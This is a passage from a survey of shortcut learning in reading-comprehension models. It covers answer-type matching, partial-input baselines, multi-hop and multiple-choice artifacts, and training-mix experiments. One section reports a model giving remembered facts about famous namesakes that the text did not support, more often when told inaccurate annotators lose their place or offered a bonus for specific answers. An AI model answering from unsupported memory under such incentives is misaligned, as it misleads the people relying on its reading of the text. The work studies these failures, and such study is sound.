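| First person in the passage | 60% | 32% |
| Most-mentioned person | 61% | 33% |
| Likeliest name given the words around the blank | 53% | 33% |
| Most common surname | 43% | 32% |
| Random choice | 32% | 32% |

This removed 49.9% of the questions. Suppressing even a single rule means removing many questions. If a rule solves 60 questions out of 100, bringing it down to 32% means keeping the 40 it fails and only about 19 of those it solves. Removing all 60 would be a mistake, because "never pick the first person" would then become a useful rule. Sugawara and colleagues similarly advised against using their own leftover questions as a new test, since filtering can introduce new biases.

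People could still answer most of the filtered questions; two annotators got 84 out of 100 right. Four neural systems did worse than they had on an older set of CNN questions. The largest drops, from 70% to 57% and from 74% to 57%, were in the two systems whose design favours names that occur often. This is consistent with the idea that they had scored higher on the older set by choosing the most-mentioned person. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including how the questions were created, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the filter.

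The filter also works only against the rules that Onishi and colleagues thought of. A program that puts each name into the blank and looks for the passage sentence with the most similar words still scored 47% on the finished dataset, and a combination of two other word-matching methods scored 51%, both well above chance. The filter had blocked two easy ways of picking a name, but something close to the second half of Weissenborn and colleagues' rule still worked.

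### What a rule's score says about a model

As Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out about their own results, a rule's score describes the dataset, not any particular model. The smallest BERT model they trained scored 50.9 on *Quoref*, more than twice their rule's score, so it must have been using something better or several rules at once. It may still have used their rule wherever that was enough. Similarly, BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2 on all SQuAD questions to 45.2 on the 15.7% that Sugawara and colleagues had left over. It clearly did much worse without the two cues, but it could still use something else to answer some of the questions.

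A model that scores the same as a simple rule may not be following it. For *BookQA* (2019), Angelidis, Frermann and colleagues collected 3,427 who-questions about whole books. Always naming the book's most frequent character was right 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a random character. A neural network they trained for the task scored between 15.6% and 15.9%, but when they looked at its answers, they did not find it systematically choosing the most frequent character.

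In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a computer-generated logic test in which a model reads a paragraph of premises and says whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. They found that the "uncertain" statements were nearly always easy to identify because their content did not appear in the paragraph. A rule based on this, with a further check for negative wording, scored 71.8%, higher than six of the ten language models they tested.

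Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 64.6% on the whole test but only 49.1% on the items that the rule gets wrong. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, dropped only from 88.8% to 83.2%, so it seems to have relied on the rule much less. Those items might also have been harder for other reasons. People did slightly better on them than on the whole test, 77.8% against 73.0%, but this is only weak evidence that they weren't harder, because just 18 people took part and each answered seven questions.

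## What models answer when the question or passage is taken away

A *partial-input test* can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a hand-written rule can only test a known one. Researchers remove something the task requires, such as the question or the passage, and have a model answer from what remains. If the model still beats chance, something in the remaining input must predict the answer. In the librarian passage, for example, a model that never sees the question can still answer "Priya".

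Researchers run this test in two ways. They can train a new model on the reduced input, so that it learns to exploit whatever cues are left, and its score then measures how useful those cues are in the dataset. Or they can take a model trained on complete inputs and remove the question or passage only at test time. This shows how that particular model behaves, but an input with no question is unlike its training data, and the model may respond oddly for that reason alone.

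### Half the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on corrupted versions of five datasets. They made the question useless by giving each passage a random question but keeping the original answer. They made the passage useless by replacing it with random text, and scattered the candidate answers through that text when the answer had to come from the passage.

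| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| *Who did What* | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

bAbI consists of 20 sets of short stories and questions that a program generates from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words. On 14 of the 20 tasks, a model that saw only the passage scored above 50%. On task 18, a model that saw only the question scored 91%, against 93% with everything. Task 3 is a reminder to look at the full-input score as well. The model did better without the questions than with them, which can't mean that the questions were worthless. It had simply failed to learn the task properly.

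In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses among ten candidates, so chance is 10%. A simpler model did slightly better without the story than with it on missing verbs (55.7% against 52.5%) and prepositions (56.9% against 55.2%). People can often supply a missing preposition from the words around it, so this is not very surprising. The stronger model in the table found half of the missing names without the story, which is more surprising.

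The result for *Who did What* bears directly on who-questions. Onishi and colleagues filtered the dataset so that their simple rules scored at chance, about 32%. A model trained without the questions still reached 52.2%, so it had found some other cue. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorised facts about particular people. Such facts can't help on the CNN dataset, which replaces every name with a code, yet the passage-only model scored 38.3% there, even though an average passage contained 26 people, places and other entities to choose from. Something besides the identity of the names must have helped, perhaps how often each one occurred.

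The low scores on SQuAD in both tests, which led Kaushik and Lipton to call the dataset unusually carefully designed, don't rule out answer-type matching. That shortcut needs "who" from the question and a name from the passage, and each test removes one of them. Weissenborn and colleagues' bag-of-words model, which had both, scored 56.2 on the same dataset. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes the general point that a low partial-input score can hide simple patterns visible only in the full input. Its examples come from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In several contradictory pairs, the first sentence mentions a camera and the second a crying child. A model that saw only the second sentence got such an item wrong, although the two words together were enough to predict the answer.

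A partial-input score can also be misleadingly high. For the question-only test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) inserted the answer at a random place in an unrelated passage. Their best model scored 98.5% on this version of SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.6% for the same kind of model on the real test. They attribute this score to the model's background knowledge and sensitivity to grammar. But an answer inserted into an unrelated passage also tends to stand out, and the higher question-only score suggests that the researchers added a cue when they removed the original passage.

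### Questions cut to their first word

A test can detect answer-type matching only if it leaves the question word in place. Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT models on complete questions from five datasets, then tested them with the first half of each question, only its first word, or no question at all.

| Dataset | Whole question | First half | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
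| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |

All figures are F1 scores. On Natural Questions, the question's first word alone yielded about two-thirds of the full score, 17.6 points more than no question. The passages are short, and annotators had picked each one from a longer article because it answered the question, so each probably contains few candidate answers of the right type. On TriviaQA, the first word added only 1.4 points. The odd rise in the SQuAD score when the question is removed comes mainly from the dataset's unanswerable questions.

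The first-word score on Natural Questions is also well above the 35.9 that Sen and Saffari got by returning the first name, date or place of the matching type. The model had therefore learned more than that rule, though the test doesn't show what else.

They then restored the questions and negated them, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often the models still gave the original answer. On Natural Questions, the score against the original answers fell only from 73.5 to 68.9, as one would expect of a model that pays little attention to anything after "who". The SQuAD model's score fell to 2.0, but it may not have understood the negation. In SQuAD's training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" had no answer, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw those letters.

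Two of Sen and Saffari's other results are weaker evidence of shortcuts. Shuffling the sentences of each SQuAD passage lowered F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5, but shuffling leaves every sentence intact, and a good reader can often answer from one sentence. When they replaced 90% of the answers in the training data with random phrases, the SQuAD model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, against 78.5 with clean data. They took this as a sign that some questions are trivial, which may be right, but the model could also learn from the thousands of correct examples in the remaining 10%.

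### Questions meant to need two passages

One response to such results was to write *multi-hop* questions, which no single passage could answer. *HotpotQA* (2018) is a dataset of these questions. In 42% of a sample, the reader has to first identify a linking person or thing and then find out something about it. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight as distractors.

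Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give the example of a question that asks for the former name of the animal a nature reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph explains that the reserve protects bonobos, and another mentions that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

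To find out how common this was, they built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and returns the answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. It cannot combine information from two paragraphs. It scored an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard. They then cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, and the model still scored 52.1. Five words often narrow down the type of answer considerably, as in "What government position was held".

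Min and colleagues also sorted 100 of the questions that involve a linking entity by hand:

- 35 had distractors so weak that a reader could skip a step, mostly because only one candidate was of the right type.
- 26 included conditions that the reader didn't need.
- 8 needed only one step anyway.
- 27 really did require both paragraphs.
- 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

People could take the same shortcut. Graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing, so the test is at least as much at fault as the model. The model did about as well as chance on questions where the shortcut didn't work, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", which requires two dates from two places.

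Better distractors helped less than hoped. When Min and colleagues chose new distractor paragraphs that were of the same type as the right ones and likely to mislead the model, its score fell to 40.7. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, its score rose to 58.4. The model cannot connect paragraphs, so it must have learned to use other cues within single paragraphs.

### Multiple-choice items without the question

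Current models are too strong for most of these old datasets, and recent partial-input work has moved to multiple-choice tests, where researchers hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. All 12 models beat chance, and GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the items in ARC, a set of school science questions.

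Some of the methods were shallow. In one item, the question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine as the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer got the item right.

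A model may also infer the missing question from the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that models often guessed the hidden question in their written reasoning and then answered it. On ARC, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The main objection to partial-input tests is that reconstructing a question from its options and answering it takes some knowledge of the subject.

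*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) introduced an automatic check that accounts for this objection. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from the options alone and guess the question. The tool flags the item only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6% once the tool stopped flagging those with a correctly guessed question. The share was 12% on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, just over a fifth on SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

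Luck could account for some of these flags. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two of them will be right with probability

3 × (1/4)² × 3/4 + (1/4)³ ≈ 0.16

With three options, as in SocialIQA, the figure is about 0.26. The rates for MMLU and SocialIQA are no higher than that, and only HellaSwag's is clearly higher. *BenchMarker* also reports that ten models scored about the same on flagged and unflagged items overall, and that removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. One would expect both results if many of the flags were accidents.

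The check may also count questions as inferred when the model is recalling items it has seen before, since 47% of TruthfulQA's items were found online. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger could not rule out recall in the earlier study either, although none of the guesses in it repeated a question word for word.

The objection is weaker for reading tests. A science quiz uses questions to find out what someone knows, but researchers give a model a reading test partly to find out whether it uses the question at all. A model might sensibly guess that someone who writes a story about a book changing hands will ask who ended up with it, but if it relied on that guess, it would be wrong whenever they asked something else.

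### When the model already knows the person

Taking away the passage raises a different problem with current models, which may already know the answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) argues that deleting text then only makes a model switch from the text to its memory, making the change in its score impossible to interpret. Some test designers therefore use the no-passage test to filter out such questions. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 11,584 questions about novels and kept 1,124, dropping most of the rest because at least one of four models could answer them without the book.

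*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested when models fall back on memory. Wang and Song took 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. A model had to fill in the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and could answer "cannot determine". Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant information, saying only, for instance, that the person had joined a choir. Each text also appeared with up to four control names, including an invented one and one that differed from the famous name by a single letter. With variations in the instructions, this came to 121,594 prompts for each of three models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6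 Luna.

The models recognised between 93% and 99% of the famous names, but under the standard instructions, none of them ever gave a memorised answer that the text contradicted. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always correctly declined to answer. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory. Told that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it gave her occupation as entertainment.

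The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered answer for a famous name than for an invented one when the text did not contain the answer.

| Condition | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Warning that inaccurate annotators lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for every specific answer | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
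| Name masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reminder that the person may only share a famous name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity's had no effect, and names that differed by one letter had almost none, so the cue was the particular person and not a general impression the name gave. Under the standard instructions, 354 of the 359 unsupported answers were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have turned up very few errors. The warning about accuracy made the problem worse, presumably because a remembered fact is usually accurate.

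Wang and Song masked the name with a neutral placeholder, which removed the effect completely. Where the text made the person's gender clear, masking also raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 100%. The reminder lowered that accuracy to 77.7% because the model became too cautious. A single placeholder would not work for a who-question, since the answer is the name itself, but a separate code for each person, as in the CNN dataset, would solve that problem.

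The texts in this study were a sentence or two long, the people were all famous, and each prompt ran once. The instructions also told the models to rely on the text and gave them a way to decline. Ordinary users seldom do either, so the rates could be higher in everyday use, including for the two models that scored zero.

### Available cues and cues in use

A successful partial-input test shows that a cue is available, but it doesn't show that a model uses the cue when it has the whole input. The same is true of a hand-written rule's score. On *Who did What*, 52 points of the full model's 67% might come from the cue that the passage-only model found, or the entire score might come from reading the questions.

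To test whether a model ignores part of its input, researchers have to keep the input complete and change that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, for a task in which a model decides whether a first sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open a second. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one that saw both. The researchers then took items that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have repeated the old answer and been wrong. The full-input model was right 76 to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "leaves open" to "implies". Srikanth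 and Rudinger concluded that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring its context, but not proof that it is.

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea and extended it to reading comprehension. They swapped the passage for a random one from the same dataset, so that the right response was nearly always "no answer". On SQuAD 2.0, fine-tuned models passed between 97.6% and 99.5% of the time, even though question-only scores on that dataset are high. On MNLI, another sentence-comparison dataset, the lowest rate was 46.9%, so some models do rely on the cues that partial-input tests uncover.

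The SQuAD result shows that these models don't ignore the passage, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts within it. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only looks for words shared by the question and the passage would do well on their test, because a random passage seldom shares many words with the question. A model that picks the name nearest to the question's words could do well for the same reason.

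## How training teaches a model to match answer types

To find out whether cues in the training data cause a model to take a shortcut, researchers can train copies of one model on different mixtures of items, keep everything else the same, and give every copy the same test.

### Beyoncé with and without Lisa

Lai, Zhang and colleagues did this for answer-type matching in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* They needed two versions of each item, one that the shortcut solves and one that it doesn't, and made them from SQuAD in five steps:

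1. Keep only questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where".
2. Discard a question if the sentence containing the answer also contains another phrase of the right type.
3. Reword the question by machine translation, from English to German to Chinese and back to English.
4. Discard it if more than a quarter of its content words still overlap with the answer sentence.
5. For the easy version, delete every other sentence that names a competing person, date or place. For the hard version, leave the passage whole.

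In one example, the translation turned "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" into "Who was named the most influential music girl?" In the passage, *Forbes* rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and the next sentence mentions an album with Lisa. To choose between the two names, a model has to match the two descriptions by meaning. If the sentence about Lisa is removed, the model can answer correctly by returning any person's name. Without the rewording, a model could have found Beyoncé in both versions of the passage by picking the sentence that shares words with the question.

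This produced 7,072 pairs, 6,306 for training and 766 for testing. Lai and colleagues checked 40 pairs by hand, half of them from a companion dataset about word matching. The shortcut solved 36 of the 40 easy versions. Of the 40 hard versions, 30 required the reader to recognise a paraphrase, six didn't, and four had no right answer because of translation errors. The labels are therefore somewhat noisy, which probably makes the measured effects smaller.

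Lai and colleagues then trained BERT and BiDAF, an older recurrent network, on ten mixtures, with the share of easy items ranging from 0% to 90%. They trained each model five times on each mixture. BiDAF's F1 score on the hard test questions fell from 69 with no easy items in training to 55 with 90% easy items. Its score on the easy test questions stayed fairly steady, so training on hard items had also prepared it for easy ones. BERT scored higher throughout, but its score on hard questions also fell as the share of easy items rose.

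One test question asks when Luther graduated. The passage gives two dates, 1501 for his entry to the University of Erfurt and 1506 for his master's degree. BiDAF chose 1506 after training on hard items alone. When easy items made up more than 70% of its training data, it still looked for a date but no longer connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree".

The experiment does not show whether BiDAF did worse because the easy items hindered its learning or because it trained on fewer hard ones. The size of the training set was fixed, so every easy item replaced a hard one, and the mixture with 90% easy items contained only about 630 hard items instead of 6,306. Training another copy on the 630 hard items alone would help separate these explanations.

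In the most lopsided mixtures, type matching alone can also answer a larger share of questions than it could on SQuAD, where most questions have several candidate answers of the right type. Type matching covers most of SQuAD only when combined with word matching, which Lai and colleagues deliberately blocked.

### What the model learns first

Both models did much better on easy questions, even when half the training items were hard. Lai and colleagues suspected that the shortcut was easier to learn. To test this, they trained BERT on all-easy or all-hard data and measured how much training and how much of the network it needed in each case.

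| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach an F1 of 90 | 250 | 350 |
| Hidden units needed to reach an F1 of 91 | 96 | 384 |

A *step* is one adjustment of the model's parameters. *Hidden units* are the numbers that a layer of the network passes on, and BERT's last layer has 768 of them. Lai and colleagues blocked some of these units and left the rest of the network at full size, because pretraining smaller versions of BERT would have been expensive. The figures of 96 and 384 therefore measure how much information the final choice of answer requires, not how large a model has to be.

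Both rows give scores on the training items, so they measure how easily BERT fits each kind of item, and a model can fit hard items partly by memorising them. The easy passages are also shorter, with less text to search, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with paraphrase. One example fits the proposed explanation well, though. Asked where the president of Brazil lives, a model trained on easy items needed only 48 units to pick the Palácio da Alvorada, the one place left in the passage. A model trained on hard items with that many units picked the Monumental Axis, another place in the passage, and answered correctly only when it could use the whole layer.

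Lai and colleagues also tracked BiDAF as it trained on mixes of easy and hard questions. In the first 300 steps, its score on easy questions rose sharply, and the gap between easy and hard questions widened. When 90% of the training questions were easy, the hard score stayed roughly flat for the next 800 steps, while the easy score held at about 85. When only 10% were easy, the hard score kept rising to above 60, and the gap narrowed from a peak of 27 points to 24.

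### Why a few hard items have so little effect

Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, the few questions it still gets wrong provide too weak a training signal to teach it anything harder. They offer this as a guess and did not measure the signal directly, but it is plausible given how training updates are calculated.

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and each item pushes up the score of the right one. The usual training method makes this push proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. Take 100 who-questions, of which 90 have passages with one name and 10 have passages with two. A model that has learned only to return a person gives the lone name a probability of nearly 1, so those 90 items exert almost no push. In the other ten, it gives each name a probability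 of 1/2. The average push over the whole set is then

(90 × 0 + 10 × 1/2) / 100 = 0.05

If 90 of the passages have two names, the average push is 0.45, nine times as strong. But even a weak push could add up over enough steps, so the explanation predicts that learning to tell the names apart will be slow, not impossible. Whether the model eventually learns this may depend on whether it can get the leftover items right another way. If there are only a few hundred, memorising the answers would also stop the push.

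*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in a much simpler setting. A small network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. In one arrangement, horizontal position alone was enough, and the network ignored vertical position. In another, with the points shifted slightly, horizontal position was not enough, and the network used both. When a network quickly learns one feature, the examples which that feature solves stop contributing to the gradient, the combined push on the network's parameters. The network then no longer learns from those examples about other features.

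Which behaviour comes first depends on what the model already knows. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied *instruction tuning*, in which developers train a general model on examples of requests and good responses. Some of these examples include a text that the model needs, such as a passage saying which instrument an invented person called Emmy played. Others include a text that the model can do without, such as a passage about Einstein playing the violin, which it may already know.

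Goyal and colleagues measured how far a model relied on the text by using passages that contradicted well-known facts. As they tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, it went from following the passage 30% of the time to 60%, then fell back to about 35%. They argue that examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors at first, so they dominate early training and teach the model to use the passage. Once the model can answer them, most of the further change comes from examples like Einstein's, where relying more on memory still reduces the error. They derived this pattern mathematically for a one-layer network and observed it in three families of models on three instruction-tuning datasets. Scores on standard tests, including SQuAD, kept rising long after the model had begun to rely less on the passage.

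BiDAF learned the shortcut first and kept it, whereas Llama 2 first learned to use the passage carefully and later shifted to a shortcut. Both results fit the idea that the items a model still gets wrong, or is still unsure about, steer its training. They also show why a developer can't assume that longer training will remove a shortcut.

### Position, shared words or type

Real datasets usually contain several shortcuts at once. To see which of three shortcuts models would rely on, Shinoda and colleagues selected training items where all three worked. In these items, the answer was in the first sentence of the passage, that sentence shared the longest run of words with the question, and the answer was the only phrase of its type. They then tested the models on items where only one shortcut gave the right answer. A model that had learned to rely on position, for example, should do well on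 items where only position works.

In experiments on SQuAD and Natural Questions, BERT and RoBERTa consistently relied on position more than on word matching or type matching. Their scores on questions that only position could solve rose sharply within the first several hundred training steps. But the models also did better on questions that only word matching or only type matching could solve than on questions that none of the three could, so they had learned a blend of shortcuts. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions that no shortcut solved. The two models share a design but were pretrained differently, so pretraining also affects how much a model relies on shortcuts.

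Shinoda and colleagues measured how much each shortcut simplifies the task by estimating the *minimum description length*, a quantity from information theory. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the questions and passages, but only the sender has the answers. The better the receiver can predict the answers, the fewer bits the sender has to transmit. An answer to which the receiver gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and an answer with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

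The receiver starts with no knowledge of the task and learns as the answers arrive. In practice, the researchers split a dataset into portions that roughly double in size. The first portion costs as much as blind guessing. They then train a model on that portion, use it to predict the next one, add up the cost, train a fresh model on everything so far, and continue until they reach the end. The description length is the total:

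*L* = Σ −log₂ *p*(right answer, given a model trained on the earlier portions)

If a pattern is easy to learn, the predictions become good early and the total stays low. Shinoda and colleagues measured this total on sets of items where only one of the three shortcuts worked. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits.

| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
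|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The SQuAD sets contain 1,400 items each, so BERT's totals come to about 3.3 bits per answer for position and 4.1 for type. The Natural Questions sets contain 4,000, so their totals cannot be compared directly with SQuAD's. Type matching takes more bits than position in all four columns, and nearly twice as many for BERT on Natural Questions. The rank of word matching varies. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, it took the fewest bits of the three, and on Natural Questions it took slightly more than type matching.

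Shinoda and colleagues also examined how the error of a model that uses one of the shortcuts changes when they shift its parameters slightly in random directions. The error tended to be lower, and to stay low over a wider range of shifts, for the position shortcut than for the other two. Training may therefore find the position shortcut more easily, although the researchers judged how the error varied by eye.

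Lai and colleagues found type matching easier for models to learn than recognising a paraphrase, while Shinoda and colleagues found it harder to learn than looking in the first sentence. This order makes sense because a model can look in the first sentence without using the question, whereas type matching requires it to connect "who" with people and find a person in the passage. However, no single experiment measured all three on the same scale.

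### The share of hard items and their number

Description length can also predict when a model should abandon a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from a version in which the sender first transmits a rule and then whatever the rule fails to predict. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost for *N* training items is

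cost of the rule + *N* × average cost of its mispredictions per item

With few items, a simple rule that is often wrong gives the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. As the number of items *N* grows, the rule's mispredictions add up until they outweigh the added complexity of a more accurate rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule for reading the passage takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "return a person". The simpler rule needs one extra bit for each passage that names two people and none for the others. If 10% of the passages name two people, that averages 0.1 bits per item, so the reading rule gives a shorter total description after 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 items. If 90% name two people, this takes about 1,100 items. In both cases, the change comes when the training set contains 1,000 passages with two names.

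On this account, the number of hard items matters, whereas on the account based on a weak training signal, it is mainly their share that matters. Lai and colleagues' experiment cannot show which account is right, because the number and the share changed together. If the number is what matters, adding hard items to a large dataset should help even when they remain a small minority.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to judge whether a digit was above or below 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while the digit's shape was reliable. A third cue, a set of small watermarks, was highly predictive in training but took many examples to learn. As the amount of training data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape and then to the watermarks, as the theory predicted. More data therefore helped at first, but beyond a certain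 point it led the networks to rely on the watermarks, which could fail on new images.

Shinoda and colleagues saw a similar shift between shortcuts in multiple-choice reading tests. Early in training, their models tended to pick the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. Later, they relied more on particular words that happened to be common in right or wrong options. The researchers suggest that a transformer can compare words almost from the start, but needs hundreds of training steps to learn a quirk of one dataset.

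If the theory carries over to text, training a model on all of SQuAD should encourage it to learn more than type matching, because most of the questions have more than one candidate of the right type. But the next simplest rule may be to choose the candidate nearest to the question's words, as FastQA seems to have done, rather than to understand the passage.

### Rebalancing the training data

An obvious remedy is to train on more anti-shortcut examples, which are questions the shortcut can't solve. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of these examples from 0% to 100% in SQuAD training sets of 5,000 items, one shortcut at a time. They then compared BERT's scores on test items that the shortcut could and couldn't solve.

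For position, the two scores met when 70% of the training answers lay outside the first sentence. Above 70%, the score on first-sentence answers began to fall, possibly because the model had started to learn the opposite cue, that answers are usually outside the first sentence.

For type matching, the gap never fully closed. BERT did better on passages with a single candidate at almost every mixture, and the same pattern held for word matching. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that rebalancing is not enough for shortcuts that are harder to learn, and suggested adding debiasing methods, which change how a model trains instead of what it trains on. The shortcut the models learned most readily was also the easiest to remove, possibly because a model that easily learns where answers are can also easily learn when they are somewhere else.

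But the persistent gap may not be entirely due to the shortcut, since extra names can make a passage harder for people too. Equal scores are a more sensible target for position than for type, because an answer in the first sentence is not obviously easier for a careful reader than one in the fourth. BiDAF, too, still had a gap of 24 points when 90% of its training items were hard. We can't tell how much of either gap comes from type matching without knowing how much harder people find these passages. Lai and colleagues' experiment does show that including more hard items in training raised scores on hard questions, which is useful whether or not the gap closes.

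### When the form of a sentence predicts the answer

In two studies from 2025, researchers planted cues in the training data of newer models. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, the cue was the sentence pattern used for each kind of fact. Much like the word "who", the pattern predicted what kind of answer to give. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the pattern came from another kind of fact, by the number of parameters in the OLMo-2 model.

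| Instruction-tuned model | Own pattern | Another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The largest model lost the most, so size gave no protection, though it did help with paraphrase. When the researchers reworded a sentence to change its grammar but not its meaning, accuracy was 53% for the smallest model and 84% for the largest. The largest model scored only 50% when the rewordings used patterns from another kind of fact.

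These drops are hard to interpret, however, because Shaib and colleagues wrote vague sentences to avoid giving hints. The one for countries states only that the first thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second, which does not indicate that the answer is a country. During training, the pattern was therefore one of the few signs of which fact the sentence was about, and a model that used it was not simply ignoring clearer information. An ordinary who-question provides that information in its other words, and these results do not show that a model would ignore them.

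Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. They linked surnames to particular facts, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. To control the strength of the link, they set a probability, ρ, that the surname determined the fact; otherwise the fact was random. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on descriptions of some of these people, then asked about others who were not in the training data.

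Several methods try to detect when a model has made up an answer. Some check how uncertain the model was about its own words, and others train a simple classifier on its internal activity. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, because a strong cue makes the model confident. If most people with a certain surname come from one city, a model can assign a high probability to that city for a stranger with that surname, and its internal activity looks the same as when it recalls a fact it has learned.

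Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose, and larger models did no better. At the same time, the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Wang, Dong and colleagues saw the same detection failure when they gave the invented biographies to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

They then looked for the effect in general models, including GPT-5, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control the cue, so they estimated it from how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often these things appeared together, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an answer over ten attempts. In two open models, most detectors did little better than chance on the answers with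 the strongest associations. This part of the study shows only a correlation, and things that often appear together may differ from other things in many ways.

The results suggest that checking for low confidence can miss type matching. A model that matches types should have low confidence when a passage contains three names, but in the librarian passage it would wrongly name Priya as the lender with full confidence.

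### Larger models and ordinary training data

The two experiments that deal directly with type matching used small models from before 2020 and data mixtures that the researchers designed. A current general model is trained on far more varied text, so the same mixtures might affect it much less. Later work uses larger models and more natural data but covers shortcuts other than type matching.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the items carried a planted cue. One of their three tasks was answering questions about a passage. In one version, the right answers always contained a date, whether or not the question called for one. In another, the right response was always that there was no answer.

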